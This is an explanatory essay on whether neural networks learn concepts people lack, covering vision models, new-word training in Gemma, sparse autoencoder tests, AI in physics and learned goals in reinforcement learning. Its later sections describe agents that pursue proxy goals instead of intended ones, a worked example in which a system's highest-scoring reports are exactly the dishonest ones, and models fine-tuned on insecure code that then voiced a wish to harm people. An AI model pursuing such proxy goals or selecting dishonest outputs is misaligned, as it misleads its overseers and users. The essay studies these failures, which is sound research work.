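The measures also differ in how much detail they can detect. The odd-one-out data mostly consist of random combinations of objects, so they mainly test broad categories such as animals and vehicles. Agreement at this level, like the similarity between models, is weak evidence of agreement on fine distinctions. A map of important pixels is more specific to each image, but it shows only where the useful information is. Two networks could both depend on a dog's ear, one responding to its shape and the other to a texture too fine for people to see.

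Some disagreement between people and models may come from how much detail each keeps. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares how people and language models compress information, gives the example of a large brown Labrador barking near a playground. A person may remember only a big scary dog near children. A model with more memory could also keep the breed and color, so its representation would differ from the person's even though every detail has an ordinary name. The paper cautions that its measures are a proxy and don't capture everything about human concepts.

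The models' age is another limitation. EVA-02 dates from 2023, and the models in Oh and Schuler's comparison are older. Newer systems differ in training as well as size, and the training objective and data had large effects in vision, so we can't assume that these trends continue in the most capable systems of 2026.

### From disagreement to a new concept

Lower agreement with people is not enough to show that a network has a concept that people lack. Linsley and colleagues show maps in which a vision transformer depends partly on watermarks, the marks that photographers and agencies print over their pictures. Someone identifying the object would ignore a watermark, so the network's map looks wrong. But people know what watermarks are, and anyone who learned that they often appear on pictures of a certain object could use them as a clue too.

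High agreement does not rule out machine-only concepts either. The objects in the odd-one-out data all have ordinary English names, so the test is unlikely to reveal a category that lacks one. The linear transformation that improved agreement can also give a feature a weight of zero, so a feature found only in the network need not lower its score.

These studies are only weak evidence about whether machine-only concepts become more common as models grow more capable. They make it harder to argue that more capable models automatically become more human-like in every respect. But the neural harmonizer results also count against the opposite view, that a network must become less human-like to reach high accuracy.

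Repeating Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with networks of increasing accuracy would be a more direct test. If, as accuracy rose, a new network could learn more from the features that people can't see, while visible features contributed less, invisible features would probably be driving a growing share of the decisions. Researchers would then need to isolate individual features and put them through the same checks as an unexplained feature in a chess network. They would also need to test whether people could learn the features from enlarged or enhanced images, because a feature that becomes obvious under magnification was only too hard to see.

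## Naming the concepts of language and scientific models

Chess players and vision researchers have to describe what they find in existing words. Language models take words as input, so researchers can instead add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train that word to stand for a concept. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim of Google DeepMind, proposes doing this both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that models get wrong.

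### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single activation in a network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. KataGo's way of judging groups supports this caution, because it looked like the human concept until someone built a ring of stones.

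They also say that a useful new word needs the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never come up, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Successful new words fall in between, some fairly precise ("doomscroll") and others vaguer ("vibe").

The concept must also be within the learner's reach. Hewitt and colleagues borrow this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help. Grandmasters made good students for AlphaZero because its strategies were more likely to fall within their zone. A word must also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", so that people can express new thoughts without a new word for each.

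These criteria favor concepts that people can learn, so a vocabulary built on these criteria would leave out any concept that people can't learn, much as the teachability filter did in chess. It might also leave out a judgement that depends on thousands of weak cues, since such a judgement may not have parts of a convenient size to name.

Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that bigger models will converge on human concepts and make new words unnecessary. They argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but that superhuman machines will probably widen it. Superhuman performance alone doesn't show this, because it can come from calculation rather than new concepts, and the trends in vision and language models are too mixed to support it.

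### Whether a long description would be enough

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful because long descriptions make concepts hard to talk about, though they accept that a long enough description in existing words may be able to express any concept. People who had no word for a house, and had to describe one each time, would find it hard to talk about houses and even harder to talk about courthouses.

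The problem is worst when concepts build on one another. Suppose that defining a new term takes 20 words, and that two of those words are new terms with definitions of the same kind. A person who refuses to use any new terms has to spell them all out. With n layers of definitions, the full description has

L(n) = 18 + 2 · L(n − 1)

words, where L(1) = 20. Two layers take 58 words, five take 590 and ten take more than 19,000. Every word would be familiar, but nobody could use such a description during a chess game. A complete description can be useless for a similar reason. Researchers can already write down every calculation a network performs, and as Hewitt and colleagues point out, nobody thinks this is enough to understand it.

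The reply is a good argument for inventing words, but it weakens the claim that existing words can't capture machine concepts. If a long description can capture a concept, that concept only combines familiar ones, and the obstacle is limited human memory, which written notes, computers and practice can partly overcome. Supporting the claim would require a concept that even a long description can't capture, and move 37 is not clearly one.

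### How a language model learns a new word

A language model splits text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a token w that occurs in no ordinary text. They then train its embedding, E_w, by choosing the numbers that minimize

average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where x is a prompt that contains the new word, y⁺ is the response they want and y⁻ is one they reject. The loss L falls as the model comes to favor y⁺ over y⁻. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word. This also means that the word can only draw on abilities the model already has.

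Two of the three experiments taught a human concept to Gemma, a language model from Google. One replaced the word "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words" with a new word trained on responses of the right length. In the test, Gemma never met the length requirements with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word.

The other new word stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target, close to the two in nine expected from guessing only those two numbers. Random guessing reaches 69% after ten guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses more varied and greatly improved its chance of hitting the target.

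In the third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word meant to give people a way to refer to a machine concept, what Gemma treats as a good answer. They had Gemma write several responses to each request and score them, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma responded effusively. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, Gemma refused to give a recipe and warned of hazardous ingredients. Training had never included "not", so the new word did combine with ordinary language.

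The effect was modest, however: Gemma gave the two kinds of response average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. People learned from the word that Gemma scores rich language highly and refusals poorly, which is also easy to say in plain English. All three experiments are useful evidence that a new word can control a model, but none found a concept that people lack.

### Synonyms that work only for the model

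A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), trained a new word in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small version of Gemma, and asked the model to explain it. The training examples used the word in requests for "a … answer" and paired each request with the kind of response wanted. The word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for a word with almost no meaning. After training, the new word made Gemma answer a range of questions in a single sentence.

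They then asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Its list included "absence" and "no", which seemed odd but possibly reasonable, and "lack", which seemed less related to the new word's meaning. The paper calls this process self-verbalization. It calls a word like "lack" a machine-only synonym if the word affects the model's behavior in the relevant way but people would not expect it to.

A machine-only synonym is different from a machine-only concept. People already know what a one-sentence answer is and what the word "lack" means. They didn't know the connection between the two, but they can learn it from a single example, much as they might when a foreign speaker uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense.

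When researchers look for machine concepts by asking models to describe them, a description can be accurate, in the sense that the words have the right effect on the model, and still mislead the person who reads it. A model could also give a sensible-sounding description that has no connection with how it uses the concept. To tell the difference, researchers have to put the description back into a prompt and see how the model responds. If a model can't describe a concept at all, that may only mean that it has never learned to connect this part of its processing with words.

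### Searching for unknown concepts with sparse autoencoders

Training a new word requires examples of the behavior it should stand for. To look for concepts without such examples, many researchers use sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder takes a network's activations x and tries to rebuild them as a weighted sum of directions,

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each direction dⱼ belongs to one feature and zⱼ is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for calculating the zⱼ to minimize

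loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|zⱼ|.

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second keeps most features at zero for any input, on the theory that a sentence involves only a few of a model's concepts. Some versions drop the second term and allow only a fixed number of features to be active. A single layer often has tens of thousands of features, usually far more than it has activations.

There are too many features for people to label, so researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most and have a language model describe what they share. Another model uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and researchers use its accuracy to score how interpretable the feature is.

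Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in several large tests. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper defending the method, describes one comparison on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In another test, researchers who wanted a model to mention a given concept got better results by asking for it than by using an autoencoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method lower priority in response to such findings.

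Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all begin with a concept someone has already named, whereas sparse autoencoders are strongest at finding concepts nobody specified. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on a headline, and an autoencoder can supply a list of candidates. This is a fair defense, but it relies on a weak sense of "unknown". Peng and colleagues explain that the researcher may already understand a concept, such as surprise, and only be unaware that it answers her question.

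Peng and colleagues' examples of features include the Byzantine Empire, criticism of Congress for inaction and "something that ends in 'it'". People seldom need the last category, but anyone can grasp it. The procedure is biased towards concepts people can understand, because Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description in natural language. A concept with no such description would show up as a feature with a low interpretability score, and a researcher looking for clear features would probably skip it.

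### Tests against random baselines

Two studies show why it would be a mistake to treat the low-scoring features as the model's private concepts.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, with about 20 active at a time. They tested four kinds of autoencoder and set each one to the correct number of features and the correct number active. When all features were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, the best kind recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. The recovered features were nearly all among the most common, yet all four kinds could account for 71% of the variation in the activations.

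An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using features that don't exist in the network, and a feature that nobody can label might be one of these. A real concept that matters in only one text out of ten thousand would probably be missing from the autoencoder's features, though such rare concepts might be the most likely to be new to people.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models, with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values. In one version, the directions could turn only slightly from where they started. It scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normally trained autoencoder, and did as well or better when the researchers used its features to edit facts, such as which country Paris is in. This version should have done much worse if the scores showed that an autoencoder had found the model's real features.

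But "slightly" lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves much room for learning. Versions with completely random directions did clearly worse at editing facts, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74, so training does find something. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

In the other study, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. In many settings, the features were about as interpretable as those from the trained models, particularly for the larger models. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the patterns must come from the text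 or from the network's design. Even a random network converts the same token into a similar list of numbers each time, and an autoencoder can detect this.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured the entropy of each feature's activity, which is higher when the activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose in the deeper layers of trained models, where features became less tied to particular words, but in random models it generally stayed lower and showed no such rise. An unlabeled feature is therefore a better candidate for a learned concept if it responds to many different words and has no equivalent in a randomized copy of the model. It should also reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder. This isn't guaranteed, because earlier work cited by Korznikov and colleagues found that the features depend heavily on the random starting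 point.

These results don't transfer directly to chess. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. They suggest that text is unusual because most words appear rarely, so its concepts are already sparse, while a useful chess concept such as a fork needn't be rare. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, the related tool that Lin and colleagues used on Leela.

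Kim and others met a similar problem in 2018, when they showed that maps of which inputs matter to a network could look the same whether or not the network had been trained. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that either the maps really are the same, or people and their measures can't pick up the concepts that distinguish them. The second explanation may be true in some cases, but maps that look the same aren't evidence for machine-only concepts, because people would also see no difference if there were none.

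### Checking a feature against nature

Peng and colleagues mention that researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to models of biological data. An advantage of these models over language models is that a biologist can test whether a feature corresponds to something real before anyone understands the feature.

Suppose one feature of a protein model is active on a short stretch of the amino acid chain in 200 different proteins, and no database lists anything of interest there. A biologist could alter that stretch in some of the proteins, alter a different stretch in others, and measure which ones still work. If only the first change disables them, the feature responds to something the proteins need in order to work.

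Even this would not establish a machine-only concept. The stretch might be a familiar kind of binding site that nobody had recorded in the database for these proteins. The feature would become a serious candidate only if biologists could not explain its importance by any function or structure they knew. They would then have good reason to study and name it, so a successful test could begin to turn a machine-only concept into a human one.

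### Whether science will stay understandable

Some scientists doubt that people will always be able to catch up in this way. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes an excerpt that MIT Technology Review published on 30 November 2026 from *The Prediction Revolution*, a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. The excerpt is about whether people can understand what neural networks learn about physical systems. In it, Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because, for him, the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

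Krenn has held a similar view of the purpose of science since before current systems existed. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagined an oracle that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They wrote that it would revolutionize science and technology, but that scientists would still not be fully satisfied.

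AI systems have become much better at physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of unpublished research problems that take leading physicists about a day each. In September, the best models could solve about 60% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. But physicists had already solved all these problems, since the test needed known answers, so the results don't show whether AI can produce work that physicists can't understand.

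Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI produces answers that physicists "can't – or don't – understand". It is much easier to show that they don't understand an answer than that they can't. If a model produces results faster than people can read them, nobody will understand most of them, even if each would make sense after a week's work. People can also, in principle, check a proof line by line and confirm that it is correct without seeing why the idea behind it works. This could happen with proofs like that of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up calculations. The Russian newspaper Взгляд, in *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), reports that an Anthropic model helped to prove it.

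Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* goes further and warns that AI systems may express discoveries in concepts that don't map onto human ones. It compares this to scientific revolutions such as germ theory, evolution and quantum mechanics, which replaced the concepts scientists had used before. The comparison is apt but more reassuring than the essay suggests, because in each case people learned the new concepts, though it often took a generation.

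The Asimov Press essay's own example of metformin counts against its further claim that people can't use a discovery unless they can interpret it. Millions of people have taken the drug for diabetes over some 70 years, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors needed evidence that it was safe and effective, which experiments could supply. The essay is more convincing when it says that people must understand enough to decide which discoveries to test, and it calls for AI systems designed to explain results instead of producing them.

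Krenn also hopes for tools that break incomprehensible solutions into manageable pieces, and thinks these tools may be AI systems. They would help most if the solutions combine familiar ideas but are too long to take in at once. But they would introduce a new risk, because the explanation would be in the tool's words, and a word can affect a model in ways a reader wouldn't guess, as "lack" did in Gemma.

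Kim tries to teach people part of what a network has learned without explaining the whole network. Взгляд reports that she turned to this approach after a personal crisis that followed her 2018 findings. The excerpt uses the grandmaster experiment as its example but says that it is hard to tell how completely the players understood AlphaZero's ideas, and that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A scientist who gets the right answer but can't explain the method will also have trouble convincing colleagues, whereas a grandmaster doesn't have to justify a strong move. According to Newsroom America, there is no guarantee that researchers will learn anything from complex scientific networks. Kim considers the attempt urgent anyway, partly because she wants her children to be able to become experts who understand something deeply.

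## Whether a learned goal can attach to a concept people lack

A machine concept can help a system choose a chess move or predict how a protein behaves. It would matter much more if it also defined the system's goal. Nobody has demonstrated such a goal, so the case for expecting one depends on an argument in which some premises are better supported than others.

### The argument

The argument applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has four premises:

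1. Training rewards what a system does, whatever concept led the system to do it.
2. Several internal concepts usually fit the rewarded cases equally well.
3. The concept that comes to guide the system's choices need not be the one its developers had in mind, and people may have no counterpart for it.
4. The concepts lead to different choices only in situations that training did not cover.

Developers can avoid the premise about rewards if they also train on what happens inside the network, as the neural harmonizer did for image classifiers. This requires a measurement of the human concept to train against. Researchers could measure where people look in a picture, but few goals have such a measurement.

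Small experiments have firmly established that a system can learn a goal other than the intended one. To show that people might have no concept of that goal, researchers would also need evidence that the system has concepts people lack and that training can favor them.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training refines a mess of shallow heuristics. They think the resulting AI will likely steer toward a goal that seems "pointless and alien" to people.

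Their main analogy is evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but left them wanting other things. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, from the same supplement, describes an online poll about a hypothetical offer. The respondent would pay one dollar, and a million children around the world would each be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents turned it down, although few offers could do more to spread their genes.

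A quick poll about an imaginary offer is weak evidence about AI. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is less like natural selection and more like breeding animals, where someone chooses which animals to keep with a trait in mind. That is a fair correction, but breeders also judge animals by what they can observe, so the premise about rewarding behavior still holds.

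The evolution analogy also gives little support to the idea that a system could learn a goal people have no word for. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them want fitness itself. It made them want things they could recognize, such as food and children, which people have words for. If training works the same way, a system's goals will at first attach to concepts it already has. Whether people share those concepts depends on where the system got them.

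### How a goal can fail despite 99.9% agreement

Take again the system that developers reward for honest reports. For one request, it can choose among 100,000 possible drafts, of which 10,000 are honest. It ranks them by an internal quantity

m(x) = h(x) + e(x),

where h(x) is 1 if draft x is honest and 0 if it isn't, and e(x) is some other property that affects the quantity. In 99,900 drafts, e is 0. In the remaining 100, all of them dishonest, it is 2.

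If we count a score of 1 or more as "honest", the machine concept and the human one agree on 99.9% of the drafts. People would call the other 100 drafts dishonest, but each of these scores 2, and no other draft scores above 1. If the system picks the 100 highest-scoring drafts, it picks exactly the dishonest ones, none of which people wanted. If it instead picked at random among drafts that score at least 1, only about one in 100 would be dishonest.

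The harm therefore depends on how selective the system is and on the direction of the disagreement. If e were −2 in 100 of the honest drafts and 0 everywhere else, agreement would still be 99.9%. The system would pass over only those 100 good drafts and still have 9,900 others to choose from. Disagreements can raise or lower the score, but a system that searches for the highest score will tend to find the ones that raise it.

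The example works the same way whether or not people have a word for e. If e depends on the number of footnotes, a reviewer who reads a few of the chosen drafts may well spot the pattern, and the developers can change the reward. If e matches no human concept, the bad drafts may seem to have nothing in common. The developers could still collect and train against them, but they would not know which other drafts to check. Lacking a word for e makes the failure harder to diagnose and repair, but doesn't cause it.

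A name may not be enough either, as KataGo's misjudged groups show.

### Translating a goal from one model of the world to another

Developers who write a goal down instead of relying on rewards can still face this problem, because a written goal can also lose its meaning when the agent's model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that understands classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If its model changes to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the new model at all. The agent then can't tell whether a situation meets its goal until it has translated the goal into the new model.

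The "ontology" in de Blanc's title means the set of states and things a model contains. Programmers can write a goal by hand only if they understand the ontology, and he points out that they may not understand one the agent has learned from experience.

To translate a goal, de Blanc looks for a map φ from the new model to the old one. φ gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old state, and the value of a new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. He chooses φ and a second map in the opposite direction to make the two models' predictions as similar as possible.

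De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. Its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map he found matches each end of the four-square corridor to the same end of the five-square one, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end.

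We can use his numbers in reverse to see how a machine's goal might look to people. Suppose people have the four-square model, while a machine has the five-square model and aims for the exact middle of the corridor. Translated into the human model, this goal has a value of 0.27 in the second square, 0.28 in the third and 0 at both ends. People would see a weak preference for the two inner squares, although the machine is aiming for one place that their model doesn't contain. Sensor readings would not reveal the mistake, because they are the same in all three inner squares of the real corridor.

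The translated goal is still useful because it correctly predicts that the machine will avoid the ends, but it can't be used to predict where the machine will stop. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models, so people might not have even this partial translation of a real machine's goal.

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* deals with goals that people want a machine to have. People care about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether someone they will never meet is actually happy and doesn't just appear so. These things are part of people's own model of the world, and some may match nothing outside it. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, for example, a machine has nothing in the world to promote.

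In the AlphaZero work's terms, the concept of a ghost belongs to H−M, because people have it and an accurate machine model does not. This is the reverse of a machine-only concept, but the two problems can occur together. If the system has no counterpart to the intended concept, training has to attach the goal to something else, and the closest substitute may be a concept that people lack.

Wentworth doesn't think this happens with every concept. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree reveals something about the others, so even a very different mind would have reason to notice them.

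In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe several ways an AI's model of the world might not match ours. It might represent the world in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects. It might predict society from abstract principles that never mention what individual people want. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, where the AI's way of predicting doesn't divide into concepts a person would recognize. They think the atoms example is useful but unlikely to occur in practice, and they are very unsure how much of the overall problem comes from mismatches of this kind.

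But their main example suggests that people may not need to understand a machine's goal or its methods. An AI called SmartVault guards a diamond, using plans too complicated for anyone to follow. Its owners only need to know whether the diamond will still be there afterwards, which is a question in ordinary terms. If they could reliably get true answers to such questions, they could reject bad plans even if the AI's goal couldn't be described in human concepts.

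### What agents in simple games learned to pursue

The clearest evidence about learned goals comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Using several small video games, the researchers produced goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a goal other than the intended one.

In CoinRun, an agent runs through a level from left to right, avoiding enemies, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the coin appeared in random places after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. If 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent learned to go for the coin much more often.

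A maze agent trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

In a game with keys and chests, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

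Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of the CoinRun agent, a critic that estimates future reward and an actor that picks the moves. The critic's estimate was highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value to the position just in front of the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

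In normal levels, "go to the wall" and "move right" describe the agent's behavior equally well. Telling these two goals apart required an artificial level, even though both are simple and easy to name. Such a test would be harder to design for a goal that nobody can describe.

A group led by Alex Turner looked for concepts inside game agents more directly. They compared activations from contrasting pairs of inputs to find directions that represent particular concepts, then added or subtracted these directions to change what the agents did. But if researchers choose the pairs for a difference they can describe, they will find concepts that already have names.

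Later work has mostly tried to correct the learned goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were placed. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned to pursue the coin after further training on levels where the coin had moved, even though it had no information about reward in those levels.

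*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a more general remedy. The regret of an agent on a level is

regret = best possible reward − the agent's reward.

An agent that values keys for their own sake has little regret on a level with three keys and ten chests, because it needs all the keys anyway. On a level with ten keys and three chests, it has higher regret because it wastes time collecting useless keys. Training that prioritizes high-regret levels will therefore use more levels of the second type. This method reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it.

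The method could be useful against goals based on concepts people lack, because nobody has to name the substitute goal to find levels where pursuing it lowers the reward. But the reward must be correct in every level. A game can supply such a reward, but developers who want honest reports can't be sure that their reviewers always recognize honesty.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents learn in a more systematic way. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, Brown and Young gave them pairs of objects to choose from, including colors and shapes they had never seen, and fitted a score s to each object so that

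P(choosing A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between in training. Shape generally mattered more than color, whereas the agent in the yellow-line experiment had favored color. The feature an agent learns to pursue evidently depends on details of the training and the objects.

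The substitute goals in these experiments were all easy to describe:

| Experiment | What training rewarded | What agents pursued in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Moving right |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | The upper right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Reaching the line | Yellow objects |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys |
| Brown and Young's mazes | Reaching an object of one shape and color | Objects that share its features, especially its shape |

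None of these studies shows a goal that people could not name. This is weak evidence that such goals don't occur, because the researchers built most of the tests around features they could already describe. They let two features coincide in training and then separated them in testing. An agent that had learned some other goal would not have matched either feature well.

The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues propose has a similar limit. It compares how likely an agent's path τ is if the agent has a goal with how likely it is if the agent has none. The first of these is

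p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R),

where the sum runs over a list of candidate goals R, and η(R) is how plausible each goal was beforehand. They tried this in a small grid world where every candidate goal was to reach one particular square. The test was almost certain that an agent heading for the target's old position had a goal, and it gave only a 7% chance to one that got stuck.

The test's result depends on which goals are on the list. An agent that skillfully patrolled a route through several squares would not fit any single-square goal, so the test might class it as having no goal. Similarly, a capable system whose goal depends on a concept people lack could appear to be malfunctioning.

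Training Brown and Young's agents on one shape or color sometimes changed how much they valued another, which might be because their concepts differ from ours. If training on crosses made an agent value plus signs too, for example, its goal might depend on a visual feature that both shapes share and that no human category quite matches. But an ordinary description such as "two crossing lines" might capture that feature, so researchers would have to test this before concluding that the goal depends on a concept people lack.

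### Whether natural abstractions make the intended goal easy to learn

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a capable system will probably already have most of the concepts people care about. Training would then only have to connect the reward to one of them, which should be easier than building an unfamiliar concept.

This is a better reply to the worry about goals built on concepts people lack than to the worry about wrong goals in general. Moving right and collecting keys are natural concepts too, and agents learned them as goals instead of the intended ones. The experiments are what we would expect if training attaches goals to simple concepts that people share, but often to the wrong ones.

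Rewards can also favor a natural concept that is close to the intended one. When reviewers decide which reports are honest, the concept "reports that reviewers find honest" fits their judgements at least as well as honesty does, and better whenever they make a mistake. A system that learned this goal would be dangerous, but people could describe the goal in a sentence.

However, the concepts that are easiest for a network to learn are not always natural to people. If an agent's reward depended on pictures like those of Ilyas and colleagues, its goal could attach to a feature invisible to people as easily as to a visible one. Nobody has shown that this happens with an agent's goal, but researchers could test it with a version of CoinRun. They could give the rewarded object a pattern too faint for people to see, then separate the pattern from the object and check which one the agent follows.

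### Whether models trained on human text keep human goals

During pretraining, language models learn to predict text, most of it written by people. Unlike AlphaZero, they therefore begin reinforcement learning with human concepts, and their goals could attach to those.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the best evidence for this reply. It suggests that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model before this later training usually still work well on its activations afterwards. Features for flattery or secrecy respond when people behave that way in ordinary text, and adding these features to the assistant's activations makes it behave that way too.

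Even when training goes wrong, the result can still be a type of character that people recognize. Marks and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then, in unrelated conversations, expressed a wish to harm people. The same examples did not have this effect when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The researchers' explanation is that writing insecure code without being asked suggests a malicious character, while writing it on request does not.

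Olah, who contributed to *The Persona Selection Model*, had earlier conjectured about alien concepts beyond human level. His conjecture is compatible with the paper's account, since the paper's evidence comes from models that learned their concepts mainly from human text. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains these models and whether it will still hold as models and training change.

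Reinforcement learning after pretraining could affect a model's concepts in at least three ways:

- **It could give an existing concept more influence.** This is what Marks and colleagues describe, and it would leave people able to name the model's goals.
- **It could change where a concept applies.** A feature for honesty might gradually come to include whatever earns a good score. It would still respond to honesty in ordinary text, so researchers might keep the old label.
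- **It could create a new concept.** This is most likely if success depends on something that people have never noticed or written about.

The autoencoder results mainly support the first possibility, but they can't exclude the others, because autoencoders can miss rare concepts.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts the account of characters for the sake of argument. It points out that pretraining text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model that becomes one through reinforcement learning must extrapolate from the characters it knows, and the result might not be what people would want on reflection. This is a good reason not to project today's results too far ahead, but a model that extrapolates badly could still have a goal that people can name.

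Yudkowsky and Soares give a different answer in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* They accept that human-like concepts may play some part in what drives an AI, but doubt that it would pursue those concepts "in just the way we really mean them". The example with 100,000 drafts shows why a slight difference could matter, but not how likely one is.

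Some of the other evidence supports the reply. Brown and Young found that what maze agents learned to value in the first stage of training persisted after the second and weakened new values. If language models behave similarly, human concepts that guide a model early in its training may keep new concepts from replacing them. The comparison is loose, though, because the agents' first stage taught them a goal, while pretraining teaches a model to predict text.

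Tomlin and colleagues' results for a self-taught Go network also suggest that a system can learn human concepts through reinforcement learning, but they are not evidence that those concepts guide its choices.

A more direct test could adapt Schut and colleagues' novelty score. Researchers would look for directions that separate the answers a model prefers after long reinforcement learning from those it preferred before, then check how well directions from the pretrained model reconstruct them. If the pretrained directions can't reconstruct one of these directions, and altering it changes the model's answers, it would be a candidate for a new concept that affects what the model pursues.

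### Whether a game program's subgoals stay tied to winning

AlphaZero may plan with concepts that people lack, but it uses them to win. Any subgoal that stops helping it win should lose influence in training. If this is generally true, finding such concepts in game programs is not evidence that learned goals attach to them.

The keys and chests game shows that agents trained on a fixed reward can pursue a subgoal even when it doesn't help them earn that reward. The agents were rewarded only for opening chests, but they went on collecting keys they could not use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier target because the agents came across them more often than they earned a reward. A subgoal that was useful in nearly every training situation can therefore start to guide behavior by itself, and this could also happen with a subgoal that people have no word for.

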